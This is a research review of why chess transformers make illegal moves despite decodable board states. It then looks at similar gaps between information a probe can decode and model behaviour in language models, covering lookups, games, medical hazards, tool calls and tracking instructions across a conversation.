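Some illegal moves point to a wrong board on their face. Balogh and Jelasity sort the failures into seven types:

- moving a piece from an empty square
- moving a piece that belongs to the opponent
- moving a piece that can't move at all, for instance because it is blocked or because the king is in check
- moving a piece in a direction it can't go, such as a rook along a diagonal
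- other illegal moves, such as jumping over a piece or castling when it isn't allowed
- writing something that isn't a move
- ending the game wrongly

They clearly attribute only the first two to a wrong board. Immovable pieces and "other illegal moves" were always among the most common types, and each can come from a wrong board or a faulty rule. If a network moves a pinned knight, its internal board may be missing the bishop that pins it, or the board may be correct and the network may fail to check whether the move exposes its king.

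The illegal-move oracle produced more of the errors that involve rules (immovable pieces, wrong directions and other illegal moves) than the other opponents did. Networks trained on random games and networks trained on all legal moves mostly went wrong with king moves, while next-token networks trained on the large sets of human or engine games had most trouble with pawns. A king move is legal only if no opposing piece attacks the destination, so the network has to combine information from much of the board. Faulty rules are therefore a plausible cause of the king errors, but an error on any of many squares could also be responsible.

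Even a move from an empty square doesn't prove that the model has the board wrong. The model could have a correct record of the board and still play the move because it was common in the training games.

### Networks trained to keep a readable board

If illegal moves came mainly from errors in a network's internal representation of the board, training the network to represent the board more accurately should make them rarer. Training the probe together with the network made the board easier to decode. With 10 million random games, accuracy on squares holding pieces rose from 88.1% to practically 100%.

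The joint probe hardly improved the moves. On ordinary test games, the legal-move rate was 99.86% without the probe and 99.85% with it. The illegal-move oracle succeeded in 97.2% of games without the probe and 97.6% with it. Giving the probe's loss more or less weight during training made no meaningful difference.

These networks come closest to a clear case of use failure, because they broke rules even though a correct board could almost always be decoded from their last layer. The low shares in the first table follow almost automatically from the probe's near-perfect accuracy. If the decoded board matches the real one, a move that is illegal on one is illegal on the other, so the 2% to 5% is not independent evidence about how these networks choose moves. Two networks trained on all legal moves have higher shares, 18.4% and 14.2%, despite equally accurate probes. Their failures may come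 largely from games that ran past move 150, where the probe had no training either.

The result also leaves open what happens in networks trained without such a probe. Joint training rewards a network for making the board readable in its last layer, and the network can do this by building a representation for the probe that it never uses to choose moves. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found a similar split in a language model that writes chess commentary. Extra training on the board improved the model's factual reasoning overall, but one variant, which used boards drawn in text characters, produced more illegal move sequences than the original model.

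Balogh and Jelasity also compared three sets of moves for each position: those that are really legal, those that are legal on the decoded board, and those to which the network gives a probability of at least 1%. The agreement between two sets A and B is the number of moves in both divided by the number in either:

agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In next-token networks with a joint probe, the decoded board always gave the right set of legal moves, but the network's own set of moves agreed with it much less. Balogh and Jelasity see this as further evidence that the probe and the network's predictions are separate.

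For networks trained on human games, this measure reflects move quality as well as legality. If a position has 30 legal moves and the network gives at least 1% probability to only the eight good ones, the agreement is 8/30, or 27%, even though the network has made no mistake about the board and gives no illegal move that much probability. The measure is more informative for networks trained on random games or on all legal moves, where low probabilities for legal moves are harder to explain by strategy.

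### Reading the board from the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's loss and one for the network's own prediction loss. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise that loss fastest. If the probe and the network's predictions relied on the same information, the two directions should overlap. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was between 0 and 0.034 in every network, so Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

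In 768 dimensions, though, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, above or below zero, so a value near zero doesn't require any special separation of the two tasks. Over 10,000 games, random positive and negative values should cancel almost completely, but the average was at least 0.008 in 21 of the 24 networks. This suggests a slight but consistent overlap.

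Other work has used stronger versions of this test. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of networks that solve puzzles, compares deleting the directions a probe reads with deleting the same number of random directions. Both deletions had similarly small effects on Sudoku and mazes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks features by how much a probe relies on them and by how strongly the model's output responds to them. Deleting features that rank high on both measures changed the output far more often than deleting features that only the probe relied on. The chess study includes neither kind of control.

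The choice of layer is a more serious problem. All of Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the network has already computed its move and only the output step remains. If the network used the board several layers earlier, the board information left in the last layer is a by-product, and its gradient would be unrelated to the prediction even in a network that relies entirely on the board.

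Edits to similar networks suggest that this is what happens. Karvonen deleted a piece at one layer of the 8-layer chess network. After an edit at the fifth layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the edited board, compared with 42.5% after an edit at the last layer and 41.0% without any edit. The network that Davis and colleagues edited successfully has the same number of layers, width and move notation as Balogh and Jelasity's networks, so those networks probably don't ignore the board altogether. The edits are better evidence than the shares that such networks use a board, but weaker evidence about violations, because they never dealt with moves that were illegal to begin with. The edits and the shares are consistent if the networks choose moves from a board in their middle layers. In that case, the last-layer probe may miss errors that matter, for example when later layers correct a square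 after the network has already chosen a move. It may also report errors that arose too late to affect the move. These two problems make it hard to say how far the measured share is from the true one.

### Unfamiliar openings and long games

The next-token network trained on Lichess games looked the most robust when games began with openings from its training data. The illegal-move oracle succeeded in just under 39% of those games. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with openings of random legal moves, which human players would rarely play. The table gives the percentage of games in which the network failed.

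| Opponent and network | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle, no joint probe | about 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Illegal-move oracle, joint probe | about 35 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 79.7 |
| Random moves, no joint probe | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Random moves, joint probe | 7.5 | 22.1 | 27.2 | 34.3 |

Much of the network's apparent soundness therefore came from staying close to familiar games, as it did for the Othello network trained on championship games. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the chess network hasn't learned the general rules.

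*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a chess network that consistently chose valid moves in positions very different from its training data. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a network that plays legally 99% of the time would still make at least one illegal move in about a third of games in which it made 40 moves. An opponent that searches for mistakes makes illegal moves even more likely.

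The joint probe, which had seemed useless, helped in these unfamiliar positions. After 60 random moves, the network with the joint probe failed less often against all five opponents, including by 15 percentage points against random moves. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so chance variation between games can't explain a gap that size, but chance differences between the two training runs could. If the result holds up, a better record of the board prevents some violations, mainly in positions where the network can't rely on familiar patterns. Balogh and Jelasity did not report how many violations the decoded board explained after these openings, where state errors would likely matter most.

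Failures in long games are less useful evidence about whether a network uses a board. Many networks, especially those trained on all legal moves, fail abruptly once a game passes 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that they don't use an abstract board that is independent of the game's length. But these networks have a separate learned vector for each position in the input, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the longest training games. After move 150, a network receives vectors it never learned to use, so it could fail even if it had relied on a board until then.

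A second set of 24 networks partly supports this explanation. They use the LLaMA design, which encodes positions by rotating vectors instead of learning a separate vector for each position. Some could play legally past move 150, although they too showed a strong bias towards that length. The results were otherwise similar. On 10 million random games, the illegal-move oracle succeeded against the next-token version in 97.9% of games, while random moves succeeded in 70.3% and the board-state oracle in 52.5%.

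### Violations without an opponent

All the shares come from games in which White was trying to confuse the probe, and they may differ for ordinary violations. Decoded boards contain fewer errors when White isn't trying to do this, which by itself would lower the share of violations that a wrong board accounts for.

The networks often fail without being provoked. When the next-token network trained on 10 million random games played both sides after the opening, 26.3% of games contained a failure. The Lichess network failed in 42.7% of games, but many of its failures may have little to do with the board. About 70% of the Lichess training games end before the rules require it, mostly because a player resigns or the players agree to a draw. Against the opponent that plays the most likely moves, this network ended the game wrongly in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0%, so it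 may often be imitating players who resign.

All 48 networks and 24 of the probes are public in Hugging Face's *chess-models* repository. Researchers could use them to collect illegal moves from ordinary games, leave out wrong endings, and read the board from the middle layers as well as the last.

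## Language models that act wrongly while the right information is decodable

Balogh and Jelasity trained chess networks together with a probe. The probe could almost always decode the correct board, but the networks still made illegal moves. Researchers have also found cases in general language models where a probe decodes the right answer from the activations but the model gives a wrong one.

These experiments mostly test wrong answers and poor choices, such as mixing up two entries in a list or making a bad bet, rather than broken rules. The results apply to constraints when obeying a rule requires the same step that the experiment tested. For example, if a prompt lists which person may edit which file, a model that looks up the wrong name could break the rule. The error rates don't apply to constraints, because most of these tests have one right answer, while a rule usually permits many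 actions. In Othello, for instance, most errors on the decoded board still led to legal moves.

### Looking up one pair in a list

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list of eight pairs, each a noun and an action word, such as "pilot: repair". They followed the list with 64 random tokens as a distraction, then a prompt about one pair, such as "The task for pilot is:". They drew new pairs for every trial, so a model could not answer from its training data.

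The model's answer was whichever of 25 possible action words received the highest score. Guessing among all 25 would be right 4% of the time, but the baseline was a stricter 12.5%, the chance of being right by guessing among the eight words on the list.

The experiment covered 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, including Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 models. Each run used 200 trials to train linear probes, 200 to choose a layer and 200 to test the result. The main measure was the probe's accuracy on the trials the model got wrong.

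Fourteen models made enough errors to measure. On average, the probe decoded the right word in 32.1% of their wrong answers, 19.6 percentage points above the baseline. The rate ranged from 65% for OPT-1.3B to 8% for Pythia-410M. Some of these correct readings must be due to chance. If the probe picked at random among the eight words whenever it couldn't decode the pair, it decoded the pair in about 22% of the errors. For most errors, then, the probe gives no evidence that the model had the right answer.

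A probe could also beat the baseline without decoding any pair, for instance by detecting which words were on the list or which came last. To check this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. A probe whose output didn't depend on the question would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The actual probes were right about half the time on average, so their outputs do depend on the noun in the question. This control pools questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong, so it is weaker evidence about the errors alone.

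In a second implementation, with four pairs and no distraction, the right word was decodable in 47% to 80% of wrong answers across eight models, against a baseline of 25%. In the main experiment, the more accurate models tended to have more decodable errors. But the two best models, which answered 94% and 98% of the questions correctly, made too few errors to measure, so the trend may not extend to stronger models.

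### What a correct probe on a wrong answer proves

In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why decoding the right answer from a model that answers wrongly doesn't show that the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output. In their counterexample, there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, which are right equally often. Let Z be the right answer and R the network's final hidden state, and suppose that R = Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, then picks the answer with the higher score. Since Z − 2 is always negative, the model always picks 0 and is wrong half the time, even though the right answer can be read from R.

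| Right answer Z | Hidden state R | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model is wrong half the time, and a probe on R gives the right answer in all of those cases. But you can read the right answer from the scores just as well, because the second score is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The network therefore loses no information between the hidden state and the scores. The scores are only badly calibrated, and adding 1.5 to the second one would make every answer right.

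More generally, information about Z can only shrink on the way from the hidden state R to the scores S and then to the chosen answer Ẑ:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about Z. Comparing a probe with the model's answer covers both steps at once. Finding out whether the first step loses information requires comparing a decoder that reads R with one that reads S.

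Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, with six pairs per list and different prompt wordings for training and testing. On the fully trained model's 193 wrong answers, the hidden state had no detectable advantage over the scores. The decoder for the hidden state was right 14.0% of the time, and the decoder for the scores was right 18.1% of the time.

This is a weak test, because guessing among the six listed words would be right 16.7% of the time. With about 20 training examples per word and a new wording, neither decoder could recover much information. The test also covers only the final output step, whereas the probes in the first paper mostly used earlier layers, and the answer may become harder to decode between those layers and the last. So the follow-up doesn't determine whether the network loses information, but it does show that the gap between probe and answer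 isn't enough to determine this.

The two papers also show how much the count of use failures depends on the probe. In four setups that varied in list length, choice of layer and prompt wording, a decoder found the right word in 14%, 64%, 83% and 95% of the wrong answers given by the same model, the fully trained Pythia-1.4B.

In one setup, the probe was right on 225 of the model's 272 errors (83%). Many of these errors were not near misses, since in 147 of the 225 the model gave the right word a probability below one in six.

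A probe can also detect a relevant fact almost perfectly without predicting which answers will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Llama and Qwen models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly changed the answer to an earlier step. Linear probes distinguished changed problems from unchanged ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But the same probes did no better than chance at predicting which changes would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

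Replacing the changed step with a newly generated one made the probe raise far fewer alarms, but the models' accuracy didn't rise to match. The models solved 23% to 31% of the unchanged problems, and the changes lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points. The changes therefore caused few wrong answers, which makes the estimates of how well failure can be predicted imprecise.

### When the facts change

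Many constraints depend on state that changes, but the pairs in the binding task stay the same throughout a trial. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried a version in which a later instruction replaces one of the pairs. When Pythia-1.4B made errors in this version, the probe identified the right word 30.7% of the time, which they describe as near the baseline (presumably 25%, for lists of four pairs). The figure was 28.4% when a pair applied only within a stated part of the text. Telling the model that later instructions override earlier ones did not improve accuracy, which was 22.1% with this rule in the prompt and 24.9% without it.

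The clearest evidence of unused information comes from facts that the prompt states once and never changes. When a later instruction replaced the fact and the model erred, the probe usually got the fact wrong too, so most of those errors look like state errors. This result comes from one small model and a linear probe, but Ravulapalli and Chadha found something similar in a task that involves tracking objects in boxes. Their probes read an object's original location with 54% to 87% accuracy and its updated location with at most 29%. Tang and colleagues also found no running record of the boxes that a linear probe could read.

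Ravulapalli and Chadha found a gap between what a probe could decode and what the model answered in six models that had to follow a variable through a Python program. On the models' errors, the probe recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the baseline. But it never did better than the models' own output scores, and the right value was often the model's second choice. As in the two-answer example, the information had reached the output scores, but the wrong value still scored highest.

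In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games where players must infer the relevant facts from what others do. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a table in the prompt lists the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate. Another game is a three-player version of poker, and the third is The Chameleon, a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word the others share.

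Sobotka and colleagues compared linear probes with the models' answers to questions about the hidden facts. The probes were more accurate for four of the five facts tested, including the opponent's strategy and the hidden cards. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout instead of a trained probe.

The decoded estimates also responded less and less correctly to new evidence as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type 40%. Seeing an A should double the odds of the first type, which raises the log odds by log 2, or about 0.69. In general, after an action a, the correct change is

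change in log odds = log(probability of a for type 1 / probability of a for type 2)

Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the actual changes in the estimates and the correct changes. It fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the A/B game and by the third turn in the other two games. The changes also became too small for the new evidence. An agent with this weakness could start with a good picture of a situation that gradually becomes less accurate as the situation changes.

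### Measuring the gap between information and action

For the A/B game, Sobotka and colleagues also calculated how much better the models would do if they acted on the decoded estimates. If b(x) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays x, and u(a, x) is the model's payoff from playing a against x, the best action is the one that maximises

b(A)·u(a, A) + b(B)·u(a, B)

Choosing actions this way would have given a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games.

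That figure exaggerates how often the models chose badly. The comparison uses the probabilities a model assigns to A and B, so a model that plays the better action 99% of the time still counts as improvable. A more useful result is that Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34.4% of the possible gain over random play. Acting on the decoded estimates would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining gain.

Some of the poor choices come from failing to compare payoffs rather than from ignoring information about the opponent. The experimenters drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action earns more whatever the opponent does. In the example prompt, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's action, and B earns 9.6 or 7.9. Choosing B over A therefore requires no estimate of the opponent's strategy.

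The models also favoured the letter A. When the best action was labelled A, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave the same action a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Here, an influence unrelated to the state clearly overrode a better choice.

The decoded estimate may be simpler than the word "belief" suggests. A linear predictor given only the raw game information estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so counting the opponent's past moves may be enough for near-optimal play in this game.

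Sobotka and colleagues could not read the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, so they compared its actions with its stated estimates. The gap largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds a gap between belief and action, in an agent that moves around a grid where the experimenters can compute the best action. The study infers the agent's preferences from its behaviour, so it can distinguish a false belief about the grid from a preference for a worse outcome.

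A medical task is closer to a constraint, because the model is prompted to recommend action whenever it finds a hazard. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous, for instance because of a dangerous drug combination. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points.

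The difference between the two figures has no clear meaning because they measure different things. The 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged at one alarm threshold, while the AUROC does not depend on a threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 98.2% could flag 45% of hazards or nearly all of them, depending on its threshold.

Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. At its best layer, the probe classified 385 of the 400 messages correctly (96.25%), while the model's own responses were right for 281 (about 70%). Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of the 144 hazards (89.6%), so its share of hazards caught is still at least 44 points higher than the model's.

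Much of that gap comes from how Basu and colleagues scored the responses. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Under a refined version, the model received credit for 105 of the 144 hazards, or 72.9%, which reduces the minimum gap to about 17 points.

The probe may also have relied partly on writing style. A doctor wrote half of the study's messages, and 66% of those were hazardous, compared with only 6% of the real messages that made up the other half. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would score an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%. The probe did better, but its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, where the network has done little more than process the words. The probe may therefore have learned from its labelled examples which words go with hazards, whether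 or not the model itself had identified the danger.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models call a calculator or a search engine when they need one. A tool counted as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Four Qwen3 and Llama models made the wrong decision on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly made calls it didn't need, while Llama-3.2-3B skipped a necessary call on 39% of the problems.

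Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to read whether a tool was necessary and another to read whether the model would call it. They report that the necessity probe was right in most cases where the model decided wrongly. This count may include questions they trained the probe on, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

A later test on new questions gives a safer estimate. It forced the model to call the tool when the probe read "necessary" and prevented a call otherwise, which means that any remaining wrong decisions were the probe's errors. Those errors can account for at most 9.4 of the original 41.6 percentage points in the first row of the table, so the probe must have been right in at least 77% of Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions on arithmetic.

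| Model and questions | Wrong decisions, model's own choice | Wrong decisions, following the probe | Minimum share of the model's wrong decisions where the probe was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

The claim that the probe was correct in most cases where the model decided wrongly therefore holds for arithmetic, but these figures can't confirm it for factual questions. Arithmetic is also easier for a probe, because a problem's length and the size of its numbers indicate how difficult it is. The probe could be detecting these features rather than the model's assessment of its own ability.

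In the last layers, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. This is consistent with the models not basing their tool calls on the decoded necessity, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this by shifting activations along the necessity direction. They argue that such a test would mean little because no output directly shows the model's internal assessment. However, the same difficulty applies to board edits, which are still informative.

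### Why some corrections work and others fail

If a model has the right answer in a form that a probe can read, an experimenter might use the probe to correct the output. Ravulapalli and colleagues did this by shifting the activations from the model's answer towards the probe's:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_p − μ_m) / ‖μ_p − μ_m‖

Here h is the activation vector at the end of the question. The vector μ_p is the average activation in training trials where the probe's word was the right answer, and μ_m is the average in trials where the model's word was. With α = 0.5, the shift is half as long as h. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes.

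In this experiment, the lists had six pairs and the distraction was 256 tokens long. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average. For five of them, the table shows the share of wrong answers that became right when the shift pointed toward the probe's word, toward the true answer, or in a random direction.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repaired, probe's word | Repaired, true answer | Repaired, random |
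|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 94% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 94% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 100% | 18% |

A correction can fail because the probe points to the wrong word. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, shifting towards the true answer repaired 94% of errors, but shifting towards the probe's word repaired only 31%. It can also fail because the shift has too little influence on the output, as in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where even shifting towards the true answer repaired only 18%. A wrong probe can also turn correct answers into errors, as happened to between 3% and 36% of them across the eight models.

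Basu and colleagues had much less success with missed hazards. They tried three methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and one on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. Two of the Qwen methods shifted activations along the average difference between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed.

| Correction | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
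| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, shift at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, shift at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random shift, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The most important difference is probably that the binding correction is specific to a particular answer. A shift towards "repair" makes the model more likely to output that word, whereas a shift towards "hazards the model caught" is the same for every message and carries no information about which danger is present or what to recommend.

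Attempts to steer models towards correctness in general have had similar trouble. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that probes could detect whether a model's arithmetic reasoning was correct, but steering along the probes' directions did not consistently improve the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing such a direction in small tests, and none reliably raised the success rate on new questions. One possible reason is that correct answers are more common on easy questions, so a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may partly represent how easy a question is. Shifting a hard question's activations along that direction doesn't solve the question.

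The labels were also a problem in the hazard study. Of the 79 hazards that Qwen supposedly missed, the refined scoring program counted about 40 as caught, so many of the errors that the corrections were meant to fix were not errors. Basu and colleagues also computed the shift from these labels, so it partly separated two ways of phrasing the same advice.

The weaker shifts may also have been too small, because Basu and colleagues did not scale them to the length of the activation vector. At strength 1, the layer 23 shift fixed five hazards and lost five, no better than a random direction. The model also had to write a response of up to 300 tokens, whereas the binding task needs only one.

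*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), another study of medical errors, suggests that steering may fail to correct them because features overlap. If several features share a direction, steering one disturbs the others. The study contrasts this with refusal of harmful requests, where the relevant direction is more specific and steering works better.

Even a successful repair doesn't show that the model had stored the right pair and failed to use it. Shifting activations towards the average for "repair" may make the model more likely to output that word, whatever pair it has stored. Ravulapalli and colleagues could fix at least 99% of errors by adding the true answer's output direction at the last layer, which involves no lookup. The Othello edits are stronger evidence because changing one disc changed a whole set of legal moves. A comparable test would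 change the stored link between a noun and its task, then check whether differently worded questions about that noun all get the new answer.

Interventions closer to the action tend to have larger effects. When Cheng and colleagues shifted activations along the direction for calling a tool, they reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions. They used the known right answer to decide which way to shift, so the result shows that they could control the action, but not that they could correct it using the decoded need for a tool. By contrast, when Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's estimate of its opponent's strategy in the A/B game, its play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%.

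Putting the decoded information into the prompt can also work better than editing activations. In separate runs on six models, Ravulapalli and colleagues wrote the decoded pair into the prompt before the question, which raised accuracy by 0.205 on average and by 0.407 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which had barely responded to the activation shift. The probe accuracy in their main experiment is too low to explain the larger gain, so these runs may have used a better probe. Sobotka and colleagues found that written estimates changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, so a model can also misuse information it is given as text.

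Editing a model's activations can change its output even when probes fail. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the output even though three different decoders had failed to decode the answer.

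## Whether models represent written instructions and their own compliance

In the lookup experiments, the prompt supplied facts and the model had to retrieve the right one. When a user writes "use at most 80 words and no commas", the prompt supplies constraints instead. The state then consists of the instructions in force and how well the text so far complies with them. The user can amend or withdraw instructions, and compliance can change with every word the model writes.

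A long list of instructions makes a violation almost certain. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules at once, most of them about words to include or avoid. With 80 rules, almost no response met them all in any of the four prompt formats. The models may still have kept track of the list, because a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 80 in fewer than 2% of its responses.

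### Instructions that change during a conversation

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested models on dialogues of four to eight turns in which the user adds, changes and removes formatting rules. A user might ask for a summary in bullet points, limit it to 100 words, drop the bullets, ask about something else and then return to the summary. The model should then keep the summary within 100 words and not use bullets.

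A program compiles the true state from the user's edits, as a set of active constraints and a set of withdrawn or replaced ones. Other programs check each response and compute two scores:

persistence = share of the active constraints that the response meets

relapse = share of the withdrawn constraints that the response still meets

Relapse counts only rules that an ordinary response would rarely meet by chance. For example, most responses don't contain "very", so its absence isn't evidence that the model is still following a withdrawn ban on the word.

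In 240 dialogues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met 88.7% of the active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Forgetting may not explain the whole drop, because the dialogues start with one or two constraints and can later have three, and only the longest dialogues reach an eighth turn.

Varshney and Yadav then asked the model to write out the current constraints before each response. This lowered overall persistence from 79.3% to 58.7% and raised relapse from 10.9% to 16.2%. The model's lists matched the true state only 0.3% of the time.

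That last figure may overstate how much the model forgets. A list counted as correct only if it matched exactly, and the model always left the part for withdrawn rules empty. Every list after the first withdrawal or amendment was therefore marked wrong, even if it had all the active rules right. But the lists also had other faults, such as missing rules and rules the user had never given.

### Giving the model the right list

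A program outside the model can instead log the user's edits and add the rules currently in force to every request. Varshney and Yadav tested this with the true set of current rules, so their test gives a rough estimate of how many violations occur because the model loses track of which rules apply.

The test used 300 dialogues that included some unusual types of rule. The list raised persistence, the share of active constraints that the model kept, from 79.9% to 87.7%. This eliminated about two-fifths of the violations, and the rest remained even though the model had the right list. Some of those probably reflect a lack of skill, for instance at counting words. Forgetting may explain less than two-fifths of the violations, since repeating a rule in every request also makes it more prominent.

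Relapse was 14.8% when the program's record listed only the active rules, and 38.0% when it also listed the withdrawn ones under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. Mentioning a rule seems to make this model more likely to follow it, even when it is instructed not to.

### Training a model to keep its own list

Varshney and Yadav also trained the model to keep the record itself, in three stages:

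1. The model practises following single instructions, writing out the state of a dialogue, and responding when given the true state.
2. It writes a state and a response for each turn of new dialogues. A program keeps only the turns with an exactly correct state, no broken rule and no relapse, and the model trains on those.
3. It trains on 931 pairs of its own responses, learning to prefer the better one in each. In about 70% of the pairs, the worse response follows a withdrawn rule. In the rest, it breaks an active one.

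The table gives results for 240 dialogues with the types of rule used in training.

| Model | State written correctly | Persistence | Relapse | Dialogues with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 79.5% | 11.0% | 27.5% |
| Original, given the true active rules | – | 89.0% | 8.4% | 46.2% |
| After stage 1 | 98.1% | 92.6% | 28.1% | 32.5% |
| After stage 2 | 91.6% | 93.7% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
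| After stage 3 | 89.3% | 90.4% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

After stage 2, the model wrote the correct state on more than 90% of turns, including which rules the user had withdrawn. But it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the original model did. The written state had errors on only 8.4% of turns, probably too few to explain most of these relapses. If the written state is the model's record of the rules, many of the relapses are analogous to use failures, because the model recorded the withdrawal correctly but followed the rule anyway.

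But a model can write a correct list without using it, just as a network can hold a decodable board that it doesn't use. Varshney and Yadav also ran the stage 2 model without letting it write the list first. Persistence fell from 93.7% to 85.5%, so the list seems to help with active rules. Relapse also fell, from 25.8% to 20.3%, though it should have risen if the model had been using its list of withdrawn rules to avoid them.

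Stage 3 took only 59 training steps and cut relapse to 4.2%, but the written states became slightly less accurate. Two control runs suggest that the relapse pairs caused this reduction. Swapping the labels in half of the pairs removed the benefit, and using only pairs about active rules made relapse more common. Varshney and Yadav conclude that tracking the rules and obeying them are separate skills, which seems right for this model.

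The evidence is less clear for types of rule that the model never saw in training. The model wrote the correct state only about half the time on dialogues that included them, so many relapses there could come from a wrong list. The training also made the model worse at IFEval, a standard test of single-turn instructions, where the share of prompts for which it met every instruction dropped from 72.5% to 66.0%.

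### Looking for a general sign of compliance

A written list shows which rules a model can output. Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that a response will follow the rules or is already following them.

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) introduced an early tool of this kind, the SAT Probe. The paper treats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. For example, a request for a book by a certain author from a certain decade has two constraints. The SAT Probe is a linear classifier that uses the model's attention to the words of each constraint to predict whether the answer will meet it. In Llama 2 models, stronger attention to a constraint was associated with more accurate answers. But a model that names a book by the wrong author often lacks the relevant fact, so the probe is closer to detecting factual errors than disobedience.

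In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested whether activations can predict if a model will follow ordinary instructions. They gave models tasks that each included a checkable instruction, labelled each response a success or a failure, and trained linear probes to predict the label from activations before the response began. The probes had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance, on new types of instruction.

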